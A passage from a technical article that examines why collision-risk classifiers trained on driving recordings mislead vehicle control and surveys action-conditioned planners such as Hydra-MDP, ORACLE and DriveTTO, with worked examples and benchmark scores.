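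| Brake at 8 m/s² | stops 5 m short | hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s |
| Move 2 m sideways | hits the car alongside | clears the obstacle |

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ m to stop. If the obstacle is 20 m away, the car hits it at $\sqrt{400 - 2 \times 8 \times 20} \approx 8.9$ m/s. To steer around it instead, the car has to move 2 m sideways in one second. A constant sideways acceleration $a$ moves it by $at^2/2$, so this requires 4 m/s², about half of what tyres that can brake at 8 m/s² should manage. The car is then moving sideways at 4 m/s and has to steer back to stop its sideways motion. At 8 m/s², this takes another half second and another metre, so the free lane has to stay free until then.

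A classifier that scores the risk of collision over the next three seconds, assuming the car holds its course, should output 1 in both scenes. A rule that chooses an action from this score alone must choose the same action in both, but no single action avoids both collisions. A more accurate classifier would not help, because both scores are already correct. Scoring the outcomes of what recorded drivers did would not help either. If half of them crashed in each scene, both scores would be 0.5.

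The score does not determine how hard to brake either. Stopping before an obstacle 30 m away requires braking at 6.7 m/s² or more, and stopping before one 50 m away requires at least 4 m/s², but both obstacles are less than three seconds away and score 1. The right steering also depends on how hard the car brakes. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² while steering around the obstacle 20 m away, it takes about 1.2 seconds to cover that distance, and a sideways acceleration of 2.7 m/s² is enough to avoid the obstacle.

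### The stopped queue

The second problem is that the score includes the skill of the recorded drivers. Suppose 1,000 of them approached a queue of stopped cars at the same speed and distance. Of these, 999 braked in time, and one was looking at a phone and crashed. A well-calibrated classifier reports a risk of 0.001, because

$$0.999 \times 0 + 0.001 \times 1 = 0.001,$$

where 0 is the risk if the driver brakes and 1 is the risk if the driver carries on. A controller that reads 0.001 as permission to continue will drive into the queue every time. Even the cautious threshold of 0.2% worked out earlier for gentle braking would not save it.

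In an assisted car, 0.001 is the right collision probability because the driver has almost certainly seen the queue and is about to brake. A warning would nearly always be unnecessary. The same estimate does not apply to a driverless car that waits for the alarm before braking, because it assumes that a human driver will brake.

A classifier that runs continuously gives some protection, because its score should rise as the car gets closer without slowing down. A driver travelling at 20 m/s who brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² has to start 67 m from the queue. A car still doing 20 m/s at 40 m probably has an inattentive driver, and such cars crash more often in the recordings. But the score rises only after a careful driver would have braked, and there are few recordings of such cars to train the classifier on.

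### Prediction under intervention

This problem is well known in medical statistics, because doctors treat the patients whose risk they predict. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) discusses patients who start treatment after the prediction but before the outcome. A driver who brakes after the classifier has produced its score likewise intervenes between prediction and outcome.

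One example is QRISK, a British calculator for the risk of heart attack and stroke. According to *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, guidelines say doctors should consider statins for anyone whose ten-year risk exceeds 10%. Developers built the latest version, QRISK3, on people who were not taking statins at the start, but ignored whether they began later. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, point out that this makes the calculated risk lower than the risk without treatment. A doctor who mistakes the calculated risk for the risk without treatment may not treat patients who need statins.

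Van Geloven and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "risk" when treatment may follow the prediction. Each has a counterpart in the stopped-queue example. For the second row, suppose that 20 of the 999 drivers braked so late that annotators would call the event a near-collision.

| Meaning of risk | Counterpart in driving | Value for the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | a collision, whatever the driver does | 0.001 |
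| Composite | a collision or a near-collision | 0.021 |
| While untreated | a collision before the driver brakes | 0.001 |
| Hypothetical | a collision if nobody brakes | 1 |

They argue that only the hypothetical risk can inform the decision to treat, because the other three depend on how people in the data were treated. Labelling near-collisions as positives, as Nexar does, therefore helps only partly. It raises the score for the queue from 0.001 to 0.021, but the 979 drivers who braked in good time still count as evidence that the situation is safe.

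Estimating the hypothetical risk from recordings requires three assumptions. Exchangeability means that the data include everything that affects both the decision to brake and the chance of a collision, so it fails if the driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the camera missed. Positivity means that in every kind of situation some drivers did not brake. If only one driver in 1,000 did not brake, 10,000 recorded approaches contain about ten examples. Consistency means that the risk without braking would be the same in a world where braking did not exist, but pedestrians would surely cross differently if they knew that no car would brake.

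In a simulator, the developer can make the car carry on without responding. Similarly, the ego vehicle used by Strickland and colleagues followed a script and never reacted to the other car. Their score therefore estimated the risk for a driver who does not respond, and dashcam recordings contain few such drivers.

A risk score learned from recordings also becomes inaccurate when driving habits change. *From algorithms to action*, a paper on cancer care, observes that ordinary prediction models assume doctors will keep making the same decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that pooled historical data hide the effects of past interventions, so a model may fail where those interventions differ. For example, if many of the recorded cars had automatic emergency braking, a classifier trained on those recordings would understate the risk for cars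 without it.

Some researchers still consider ordinary risk scores useful despite this limit. In psychiatry, Krishnadas and colleagues concluded that non-causal prediction models may be futile or even harmful. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, call this overstated, because such models are meant to estimate the probability of an outcome, not the effect of changing anything. This is a fair defence of collision-risk classifiers that warn an attentive driver or select video clips for review. It does not cover their use in vehicle control, because choosing a manoeuvre requires knowing its effect.

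### How a deployed system changes its data

A system that prevents collisions also removes them from the data later used to train it. Suppose it flags 1,000 moments with a calibrated collision risk of 10%, and braking averts 90 of the 100 expected collisions. In the new recordings, only 1% of these moments end in a collision. The classifier now appears to overestimate the risk tenfold, although its estimate of the risk without braking was correct.

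*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for a simplified medical setting, with one yes-or-no patient feature and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. In this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions. Each score still goes with the same frequency of bad outcomes, so using the model has changed nothing.

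A harmful policy can improve a model's measured performance. In one published example, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours shorten life but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit. These patients die sooner, as predicted, and the model distinguishes short from long survival better than before. Uber's rule against braking when it would only reduce the force of an impact was similar, because it made severe collisions more likely.

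Retraining on the new recordings creates another problem. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) compares this to flu vaccination. A high predicted risk leads to widespread vaccination, flu becomes rare, and a model trained on the new data predicts so little risk that vaccination seems unnecessary. In the driving example, the retrained classifier scores the dangerous moments at 1%. If the car brakes only above 2%, it stops braking for them, and all 100 collisions return. The next round of training restores the score to 10%, and the cycle repeats. The paper shows that repeated retraining can leave the scores oscillating between two values.

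If the response grows smoothly with the score, the scores may settle down instead. Suppose the share of collisions averted is five times the previous score $\rho_n$. Then

$$\rho_{n+1} = 0.1\,(1 - 5\rho_n),$$

and the scores run 0.1, 0.05, 0.075, 0.0625 and so on towards 0.067. This final score is accurate for cars that use the system, but too low for a car that does not brake. It also triggers a weaker response than the original score did, and the share of collisions averted drops from a half to a third.

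Liley and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, a hold-out group in which nobody acts on the score. For a warning system, this could mean running the classifier in some cars without issuing warnings. In the first example, every 1,000 flagged moments in the hold-out group would result in 90 avoidable collisions, which is hard to justify once the system is known to work.

### "Brake if risky" as a controller

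A rule such as "brake fully if the score exceeds 0.9" is a controller, and automatic emergency braking shows how useful such a controller can be. But the score determines only when the response begins. The designer chose full braking in advance because slower impacts do less harm and a car braking in its own lane usually endangers others less than one that swerves, and the classifier provides neither of these facts.

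The designer's choice is often good enough. In the scene with the obstacle at 20 m, full braking does not avoid the collision, but it removes 80% of the car's kinetic energy before the impact. However, braking does nothing if the ego vehicle is waiting at a red light and a lorry approaches from behind too fast to stop. The best action may then be to pull forward. A classifier trained on collisions from every direction would give both scenes a high score.

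A collision probability does not measure how much braking is needed, so braking in proportion to the score can fail, for example if 0.5 gives 4 m/s² and 1 gives 8 m/s². At a constant 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle 30 m ahead at about 13 m/s, although full braking would have stopped it. The score may also be lower in fog just because less is visible, even though the car needs at least as much distance to stop.

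When the system responds to every warning in the same way, the classifier's recall can be a poor guide to how many collisions the system prevents. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) studied hospital alarms in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* and showed that the number of correct alarms on past data is only an upper limit on the number of bad outcomes prevented. Two models can have the same recall even if one finds mostly patients whom treatment would save and the other finds mostly patients whom it would not.

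Suppose two collision-risk classifiers each detect 50 out of 100 collisions. One detects cars that pull out 0.3 seconds before the impact, and the other detects stopped queues three seconds ahead. Full braking prevents nearly all the collisions with queues but almost none of the others. Schuler and colleagues note that counting correct alarms is a fair way to compare models if the response works equally well for everyone, but in traffic it clearly does not.

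### Steering learned as classification

A classifier can steer a car if its classes are steering angles. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in CARLA, a driving simulator, in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*. They used a modified version of PilotNet, which NVIDIA designed to steer from camera images. They divided the steering range, from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), into intervals of 0.1 and trained the network to predict which interval the driver or the simulator's autopilot had chosen. One version used the same cross-entropy loss as a collision-risk classifier, but it predicted an action instead of an outcome.

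Classification can have an advantage over predicting a single steering angle. Michelmore and colleagues describe a car approaching an obstacle in the middle of the road, where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.45 to steering at −0.5, 0.45 to +0.5 and 0.10 to going straight. A network that outputs a single angle is usually trained to minimise squared error, which is lowest on average at the mean of the distribution. The mean is 0, so the car drives straight at the obstacle, because the expected squared error is 0.225 for going straight and 0.475 for swerving to either side. Choosing the most likely class instead makes the car swerve to one side or the other.

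They also wanted to detect when the network was unsure, so they used Bayesian networks and approximated the distribution over weights by three methods: Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, which fits a simple bell-shaped distribution to the weights, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that draws samples without assuming a shape. For each image, they measured decision confidence, which is the probability that a randomly drawn set of weights gives a steering angle close to the chosen one, and mutual information, which is high when the sets of weights disagree.

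The alarms had three levels:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Confidence at least 0.7, but mutual information above 0.45 | slow down |
| Confidence from 0.6 up to 0.7 | slow down and alert the operator |
| Confidence below 0.6 | brake safely and ask the operator to take over |

Michelmore and colleagues chose the thresholds after watching how the uncertainty rose as the simulated car approached an obstacle. They then started the car 40 m from a stationary vehicle. In unfamiliar conditions, the network's probability of staying safe was 0.00 without the alarms and 0.90 with them. In its training conditions, the probability was 1.00 with the alarms on, and the car never stopped to request help. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.05, and by their formula 738 simulated runs are enough to be 95% sure of such a margin.

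The rise from 0.00 to 0.90 is impressive, but the margin of error covers only chance variation between runs of the same simulation. The improvement came from slowing and stopping on a road where stopping was safe, and the designers had fixed those responses in advance. The alarms detected that the network could not steer reliably, but they did not calculate a better steering angle.

A roundabout was harder. The probability of staying within the safe part of the road across different weather conditions was about 0.77 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.91 with variational inference. All the training images came from clear weather at noon. The network with Monte Carlo dropout was the only one with a perfect score in those conditions, but it failed badly in rain, which lowered its overall figure from 0.87 to 0.58.

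A network trained this way predicts what a driver would do, so it can base its prediction on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the example of a camera image that includes a brake light on the dashboard. The light is on whenever the driver is braking, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard as the hidden cause of both the braking and the light. On the road, such a network would keep braking once it had started but might never start. A similar network that receives the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes these errors as unsolved, because researchers have not shown that a fix for one case works in another.

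### Recorded actions as inputs

A collision-risk classifier can take the driver's action as an extra input, but comparing its scores for different actions does not show how those actions affect the risk, because drivers choose them in response to danger. Strickland and colleagues added the driver's commands without a significant gain in accuracy, and even a large gain would not have shown the actions' effects.

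Suppose 10,000 recorded moments look identical to the camera. In 100 of them, the driver can see a child about to run into the road, but the camera cannot. The driver brakes hard in 90 of these 100 moments, and 9 of those 90 still end in a collision. The driver does not brake in the other 10, all of which end in a collision. The remaining 9,900 moments are harmless, though the driver brakes hard in 10 of them for some other reason.

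| Recorded action | Moments | Collisions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| No hard braking | 9,900 | 10 | 0.1% |

In these data, hard braking looks about 90 times as dangerous as carrying on, so a controller that picked the action with the lower score would never brake hard. Yet there would be 10 collisions if every driver braked hard and 100 if none did. Statisticians write the recorded share of collisions as $P(C=1 \mid o, a)$ and the probability of a collision when the action is imposed as $P(C=1 \mid o, do(a))$. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* explains, for medicine, that comparing a model's predictions with and without a treatment gives the treatment's effect only under causal assumptions. More driving recordings of the same kind would make the estimated effect of braking more precise but would not correct it.

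The same mistake can affect predictions of other drivers. In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) simulated a robot car and a human-driven car, each 15 m from the point where their paths cross. The human is driving at 8 m/s and the robot at 5 m/s, so the robot would normally give way, but it plans to accelerate hard. In simulated drives where a normally driven car happened to accelerate like this, the other car always yielded and the two never collided, partly because a driver is more likely to keep accelerating when the other is already slowing down. When the robot carried out the plan regardless of what the other car did, the human driver sometimes did not yield, and collisions became possible.

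Tests on recordings tend to favour models that are less safe to use for planning. Recorded drivers were reacting to one another, so a model that uses a car's later movements to guess what others did earlier will be more accurate on these data. Tang and colleagues tested this on Trajectron++, a model that predicts the paths of road users. With access to the ego vehicle's later movements, it improved by 13.4% on one measure of fit over a version without that access. When they prevented later movements from affecting earlier predictions, the improvement fell to 4.8%. This restriction makes the model safer to use for planning, but it would not help with the hidden child, because the missing information there is about the present.

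Choosing the action that accompanied the best recorded outcome leads to a related error. In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) simulated a car following another that brakes hard half the time, without warning. They trained a network to choose the actions that go with a requested reward, which grew with distance travelled and dropped sharply after a crash. When they requested the highest reward in the data, the network drove as if the car ahead would not brake, and crashed every time it braked. The highest rewards came from drives in which, by luck, the car ahead had kept going. Tuning the requested reward by hand prevented the crashes, but Villaflor and colleagues considered the right value arbitrary. Their method learns the driver's choices and the behaviour of the surroundings separately, then picks the plan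 with the best worst-case outcome. It had no crashes in this test.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) provides the closest evidence that something like the stopped-queue problem occurs in current systems. A world model is a network that generates video of what will happen next, here from a camera image and a planned path for the ego vehicle. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave such models images from 100 real accidents, along with the path the ego vehicle had taken. Given an image from half a second before the impact, two existing models rarely generated a collision: Vista did so in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. Most often, the generated car slowed down or otherwise left the specified path. The models had learned mainly from ordinary driving, in which dangerous situations almost always end safely, and they generated safe endings even when the input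 ruled them out.

The researchers then trained a model on accident videos as well as ordinary driving, with extra weight on the parts of the image that contain other road users. It generated a collision in 86% of the accidents, but also in 8% of 50 harmless clips from the same collection, compared with 2% for each of the older models. People judged whether each video showed a collision. The new model had trained on other videos from that collection, so its advantage may be smaller on videos from other sources.

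The models were also tested on recordings from six trials in which a pedestrian dummy crossed the path of a research van. For each of 60 images, software chose between braking and carrying on by scoring the two videos that the model generated. Once the dummy had started to cross, the software chose braking in all 30 images with the new model, but with Vista it did so in only 30% of the cases where braking was needed. With the new model, it also chose braking unnecessarily in three of the 30 images from before the crossing, and those three were taken just before the dummy moved. None of these choices controlled the van, which a human operator drove at low speed throughout.

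## Predicting the risk of each candidate action

A network can compare manoeuvres if it receives a candidate action along with the sensor data. It then estimates the action-conditioned risk

$$P(C=1 \mid o_t, a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}),$$

which is the probability of a collision if the vehicle, after observation $o_t$, carries out this sequence of $H$ actions. A planner runs the network on many candidate sequences, adds a cost for slow progress, and picks the cheapest. The vehicle carries out only the first action, takes a new observation and starts the comparison again. Engineers call this receding-horizon control.

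In the earlier scene with an obstacle 20 m ahead and a free lane, a perfect network would give a risk of 1 for holding course, 1 for full braking and 0 for moving sideways. With the obstacle at 30 m and a car alongside, the risks for the same three actions would be 1, 0 and 1.

### Learning from gentle crashes

*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version, used with a four-rotor drone and a one-tenth-scale model car. The drone's network takes a 16-by-16-pixel greyscale image and a sequence of velocity commands, and outputs a collision probability. It is trained on short segments of past flights, each labelled 1 if a collision occurred in it. Training uses the usual cross-entropy loss, so the network is a collision-risk classifier except that its input also includes commands.

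The robot has to crash in order to learn, and Kahn and colleagues wanted it to crash slowly. They trained several networks, each on a different random resample of the data, and also used dropout. If $\mu$ is the average logit for a candidate and $\sigma$ is the spread of the logits, the cost of the candidate is

$$\text{task cost} + \lambda\, v^2\, \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mu + k\sigma)}},$$

where $v$ is the speed, and $\lambda$ and $k$ are weights that the developer chooses. Suppose $\mu = -3$ and $\sigma = 2$. With $k = 0$, the risk is 4.7%. With $k = 1$, it becomes 27%, and the robot has to fly at less than half the speed to bring the collision term back to its former value. A wide spread is a good reason to go slowly until the network has learned more.

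The squared speed also distinguishes between candidate actions that all end in a collision. With the obstacle 20 m ahead, holding course and full braking both have a risk of 1, but the collision term is five times as large for holding course because the car hits the obstacle much faster.

| | Simulated drone | Real drone | Model car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 190 straight paths | 190 straight paths | 49 curved paths |
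| Look-ahead | 1.2 s | 1.5 s | 2 s |
| Target speed | 0.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Networks | 50 | 5 | 5 |

In simulation, the drone that ignored uncertainty came close to its target speed but crashed at high speed during training. Accounting for uncertainty made the crashes slower, though too large a $k$ also slowed learning. Kahn and colleagues then replaced the uncertainty term with a constant to test whether any extra caution would work as well. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety, and a constant of 100 made the drone much safer but far too slow, so the benefit came from being more cautious when uncertainty was higher.

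With the uncertainty term, the real drone had fewer collisions, especially at higher speeds, but took longer to approach its target speed. The evidence from the car is weaker. After about 15 minutes of driving, the car completed almost 70% of its runs without a collision, with or without the uncertainty term. The term reduced crashes above 0.6 m/s by 13%, but Kahn and colleagues ran each version only twice.

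This way of collecting data avoids the problem of the hidden child. Apart from a few demonstrations by a human pilot, the robot's own planner chose the actions using the same image that the network receives, so a danger not visible in the image could not influence both the choice of action and the outcome. The method involves real crashes, which a model car can survive but which would be unacceptable with a full-size car on a public road.

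### Sixty-four motions for a flying robot

Simulated crashes cost less than real ones. In *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction*, Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues (2022) trained a network called ORACLE entirely in simulation and then used it on a real flying robot 43 cm across. The network's inputs are a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance, and the robot's estimated speed and turning rate. It scores a fixed library of 64 motions, each with one forward speed and one steering angle. All the motions stay within the camera's field of view, so the robot never flies into space it can't see.

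For each of 64 candidate motions, ORACLE's network predicts the probability of a collision at each of 18 future steps. The software sums these probabilities, giving earlier steps more weight, and adds a margin for uncertainty. It discards every motion whose total exceeds the lowest by more than a set amount, and picks the remaining motion that points most directly towards the goal. This rule limits how much extra risk the robot will take to reach its goal, whereas in a weighted sum like that of Kahn and colleagues, a large enough reward for progress can outweigh a high risk. But the limit is relative to the safest motion available, so the robot still picks a motion when all 64 are dangerous.

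The training data came from a simulated robot that made random motions until it hit something. When a collision happened partway through a motion, the software labelled all later steps as collisions too. It also made copies of these motions with random commands after the collision but the same labels, since no later command can undo a collision. The simulated rooms included obstacles with holes just too small for the robot, because real depth cameras often show false gaps in shiny surfaces. The full dataset had about 1.5 million examples.

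Nguyen and colleagues compared ORACLE with a version that ignored uncertainty. Among familiar obstacles and with exact speed measurements, neither version crashed in 20 flights. They then used unfamiliar obstacles and added a 1 m/s error to the speed estimate, which is severe for a robot flying at 1.25 m/s. The simpler version crashed in all 20 flights and ORACLE in 10. ORACLE allowed for errors in both the speed estimate and the network, while the simpler version allowed for neither, so the comparison does not show which kind of uncertainty mattered. The real robot avoided obstacles in a corridor and flew 110 m through a dark, narrow mine.

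Each decision took 47 milliseconds. To estimate uncertainty, the software ran each of the 64 motions through the last part of the network 25 times, varying the assumed speed and the dropped connections. These 1,600 runs took 8.4 milliseconds in parallel.

### Stored trajectories for cars

Car planners apply the same idea to whole trajectories, usually four seconds long. Most researchers compare them on a benchmark that *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced, with about 103,000 training scenes and 12,000 test scenes from real drives. The planner receives the sensor data up to one moment and outputs a trajectory. A simulated car then follows it for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The PDM score of the trajectory (named after a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model) is

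$$N \times D \times \frac{5E + 5T + 2K}{12}.$$

$N$ is 1 if the ego vehicle causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a stationary object and 0 if it hits another road user. $D$ is 1 if the vehicle stays on the road and 0 otherwise. $E$ measures progress, $T$ is 0 if the time to collision ever falls below a limit, and $K$ measures comfort. Researchers multiply the average by 100.

*Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) won the first NAVSIM competition against 142 other teams. Its candidates are the centres of 8,192 clusters of similar trajectories, formed from 700,000 recorded human trajectories. A transformer compares each candidate with the camera and lidar features of the scene. Separate output layers, called heads, then predict $N$, $D$, $E$, $T$ and $K$, and another predicts how closely the candidate resembles human driving.

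The labels for the collision head come from simulation. In each training scene, the software moves the ego vehicle along all 8,192 candidates and checks whether it hits anyone, using the recorded current and later positions of the other road users. The network gets only the sensor data and learns to predict the result, again with a cross-entropy penalty. A recorded drive shows the outcome of one action, but the simulation labels 8,192 actions for the same scene, or about 840 million in the whole training set. Because the candidates never change, developers can compute all the labels in advance, as *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) points out.

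Separate heads scored 83.0, compared with 80.2 for a single head that predicted only the overall score. One reason may be that the overall score is hard to learn, since a single collision sets it to zero however good the rest of the trajectory is.

### Weighing collision against progress

To choose a trajectory, Hydra-MDP combines the predictions into a cost,

$$-\left[w_1 \log S + w_2 \log N + w_3 \log D + w_4 \log(5T + 2K + 5E)\right],$$

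where $S$ is the resemblance to human driving. Li and colleagues found the weights by trying many combinations. Good values of $w_2$ and $w_3$ were between 0.1 and 1, and good values of $w_4$ between 1 and 10. The weights also correct for heads that are less reliable than others, and tuning them raised the score from 83.0 to 85.7.

These weights give collisions a small penalty. Suppose a cautious candidate has a 1% risk of collision and makes half the possible progress, while a bold one has a 10% risk and makes full progress. Both stay on the road and are comfortable, and $T$ equals the probability of no collision. With the benchmark's own formula, their expected scores are about 0.78 and 0.86, so the bold candidate scores higher. It would still score higher at any collision risk up to about 16%, or up to about 40% with $w_2 = 0.5$ and $w_4 = 5$.

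On the benchmark, a collision loses a planner at most the points for one scene. In the threshold rule $p > c/(eL)$, this is equivalent to setting the loss $L$ hardly larger than the value of four seconds of progress. That is fine for ranking planners, but the same formula would make a car drive recklessly on the road.

### The successors and their scores

| Planner | Candidates | PDM score |
|---|---|---|
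| TransFuser | none, outputs one trajectory | 84.0 |
| Hydra-MDP (2024), small image network | 8,192 stored | 86.5 |
| Hydra-MDP (2024), three models combined | stored | 91.0 |
| iPad (2025) | generated for the scene | 91.7 |
| SparseDriveV2 (March 2026) | 262,144 combinations | 92.0 |
| DrivoR (January 2026) | generated for the scene | 94.6 |
| Human driver | | 94.8 |
| iDriveVLA (September 2026) | generated for the scene | 94.95 |
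| DriveTTO (November 2026) | generated, then refined | 95.54 |

DrivoR is the planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026). *Evaluation Is All You Need for Multi-Modal Autonomous Driving* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds iDriveVLA on DrivoR. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) searches for better trajectories around those that existing planners propose.

The last two planners score higher than the human drivers on progress but not on safety. iDriveVLA scores 92.9 for progress, compared with the humans' 87.5. For avoiding collisions it scores 98.9 to their 100, which means it causes a collision in roughly 1% of these four-second scenes. The humans' score is perfect partly because the benchmark's developers removed any scene in which the human trajectory scored below 0.8.

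A second version of the benchmark adds traffic lights, lane keeping and other criteria. Early results on this version came from scoring code that the organisers later corrected, so *DriveFuture* (2026) lists them separately from results produced with the corrected code. SparseDriveV2, for example, scores 86.7 with the old code and 90.1 with the new.

Results are much lower in closed-loop tests. In *SparseDriveV2*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested their planner on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. It completed 70% of the routes successfully, slightly more than the best earlier planner in their comparison. In the emergency-braking scenarios it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 83% for a rival planner, HiP-AD. It gave way correctly in only half of the cases that required it.

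Rao and colleagues tested DriveTTO and DrivoR in HUGSIM, a simulator with photorealistic images. With identical navigation commands, DriveTTO completed 52.5% of the route on average and DrivoR 48.2%. With more informative commands, DriveTTO scored 58.2 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, compared with 99.3 on NAVSIM. Part of this gap comes from harder scenarios and artificial images, but small errors also build up over a long drive. HUGSIM paused until each plan was ready, so these scores don't reflect planning delays. DriveTTO typically needs 1.3 seconds to process a scene and search for a trajectory, and a car at 20 m/s travels 26 m in that time.

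### Ten billion sequences

There are too many possible action sequences to score them all. With 10 steering levels and 10 acceleration levels, there are 100 possible actions at each step and $100^5$, or 10 billion, sequences over five steps. ORACLE's last stage handles about 190,000 sequences a second, so it would need more than 14 hours for one decision.

Sun and colleagues trained Hydra-MDP with stored lists of between 1,024 and 16,384 candidates. Its score on the second version of NAVSIM rose from 85.0 to 87.4 as the list grew, without levelling off. With 32,768 candidates, training ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte processor.

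Their own planner avoids this by storing 1,024 paths and 256 speed profiles separately. These can be combined into 262,144 trajectories, but the network first scores only the 1,280 individual paths and profiles. It keeps the best 128 paths and 64 profiles, reduces these to 20 of each, and evaluates the 400 resulting combinations in detail. However, the early scores are trained by imitation to favour paths and speeds close to the human driver's, and only the final 400 combinations get collision labels. The network can therefore discard a swerve that few human drivers would make without ever estimating its risk.

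Stored candidates are particularly weak in emergencies. Hydra-MDP's candidates come from ordinary driving, where full braking and sharp swerves are rare, and clustering tends to replace a few extreme trajectories with a milder average. To clear the obstacle 20 m ahead, the ego vehicle has to move 2 m sideways, which takes a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s². If the sharpest stored swerve at that speed reaches only 3 m/s², the vehicle moves just 1.5 m sideways before it reaches the obstacle, so every candidate has a high risk even though a safe manoeuvre exists.

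The predicted risk also depends on the shape of the candidate sequences. In a library of constant steering angles, a sharp swerve continues until the car leaves the road, so it gets a high risk. The safe manoeuvre, swerving and then straightening, isn't in the library. The planner scores the first action by the risk of the whole sequence, so it never starts the swerve, even though the car could straighten when it replans a moment later.

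Safe gaps can be very narrow. Rao and colleagues found a scene in which moving the requested end point sideways by 5 cm changed the score from 100 to 0, and the band of good end points was only 30 cm wide. Generating candidates for each scene and searching around the best ones both help. A developer can also add full braking and a few hard swerves to any library by hand, which adds almost no work.

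### Actions missing from the recorded data

Human drivers rarely steer towards a kerb or stop 20 cm behind the car in front, so a network trained only on their driving has little data for estimating how risky such actions are. Simulating every candidate, as Hydra-MDP does, largely solves this problem for stored trajectories. The problem returns when planners generate their own candidates, because a good planner produces few bad trajectories for the scorer to learn from.

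Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, studied this with two such planners, MeanFuser and DiffusionDrive. Only 8.4% of MeanFuser's proposals and 16.6% of DiffusionDrive's failed the collision test, so the researchers deliberately created near-misses and failures. Their software shifts the recorded human path sideways towards the edge of the road, or forwards towards the vehicle ahead. One forward version leaves a gap of 0.5 m, and three others overlap the vehicle by 0.2, 0.6 and 1 m. The simulator then labels all the shifted paths.

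Training on these examples raised DiffusionDrive's score on the second version of NAVSIM from 89.71 to 90.05, while the same number of random extra examples raised it only to 89.72. The choice of examples clearly matters, but the gain was small, and collisions fell only slightly. With MeanFuser, the share of chosen trajectories that left the road fell from 2.05% to 1.73%, while the share with a collision fell from 1.70% to 1.65%.

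All these labels are for images taken from the human driver's position. If the car follows a different path, its next image may look unlike anything in the data. Adding simulated images from displaced positions helps. DrivoR scored 94.0 with 65,000 such examples and 94.6 with 134,000.

### When the search finds the network's mistakes

A planner that picks the candidate with the lowest predicted risk also tends to pick the one whose risk the network most underestimates. Suppose every candidate has a true risk of 5%, and the network's logits have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest prediction will typically be about 1% with 10 candidates and about 0.2% with 1,000. In the second case, the chosen path's true risk is still 5%, about 25 times the prediction. Errors for similar paths are usually similar, so the effect should be weaker in practice. *CLOVER* (2026)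 also warns about maximising an imperfect learned score.

Rao and colleagues measured how adding candidate trajectories affected six planners, including Hydra-MDP and DrivoR. They gave a scorer each planner's 64 best candidates and then added 960 more. The best trajectory in the pool improved by 0.2 to 1.5 points, but for all six planners the one the scorer picked got worse, by 1.5 to 1.9 points.

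He et al. found a related gap in DrivoR. The best candidate in each scene scored 99.21 on average, but the chosen one scored 93.67. They attribute the gap to poor evaluation, although that explains only part of it. The best candidate depends on how other road users move afterwards, which no scorer can fully predict because two drivers in the same position can do different things. Even a perfect scorer would therefore miss some of the 5.5 points.

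One remedy is to estimate risk pessimistically, as Kahn and colleagues did by adding the spread to the logit. Another is to use a second network. On the enlarged pools, Rao and colleagues' results were 1.5 to 2.3 points better with two scorers than with one, which roughly offset the loss from the extra candidates. DriveTTO accepts its later changes to a trajectory only if both scorers predict an improvement. It raised the score above zero in about 102 of the 198 test scenes where the original plan scored zero, but reduced it to zero in 41 others. In 118 scenes the score fell by more than 20 points. A second scorer does not help when both scorers make the same mistake.

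Checking against the original plan earlier in the search reduced the number of scenes with large losses from 118 to 52, but it also reduced the share of rescued scenes from 51% to 26%. Developers can't use these figures alone to decide how much to trust the search, because Rao and colleagues chose DriveTTO's settings using the test scenes.

Training a scorer specifically on risk also helps a little. In *FIRE-Drive* (2026), it added 0.6 points on identical candidates. iDriveVLA, by He and colleagues, has a separate safety head that removes any candidate whose predicted risk of collision or leaving the road is too high. This added 0.2 points, nearly all from better progress.

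### Other road users react

*S2Planner* (2026) states that NAVSIM scores a trajectory against a fixed future, because the other road users only replay their recordings. The collision labels have the same limitation, which can make an action look too dangerous or too safe.

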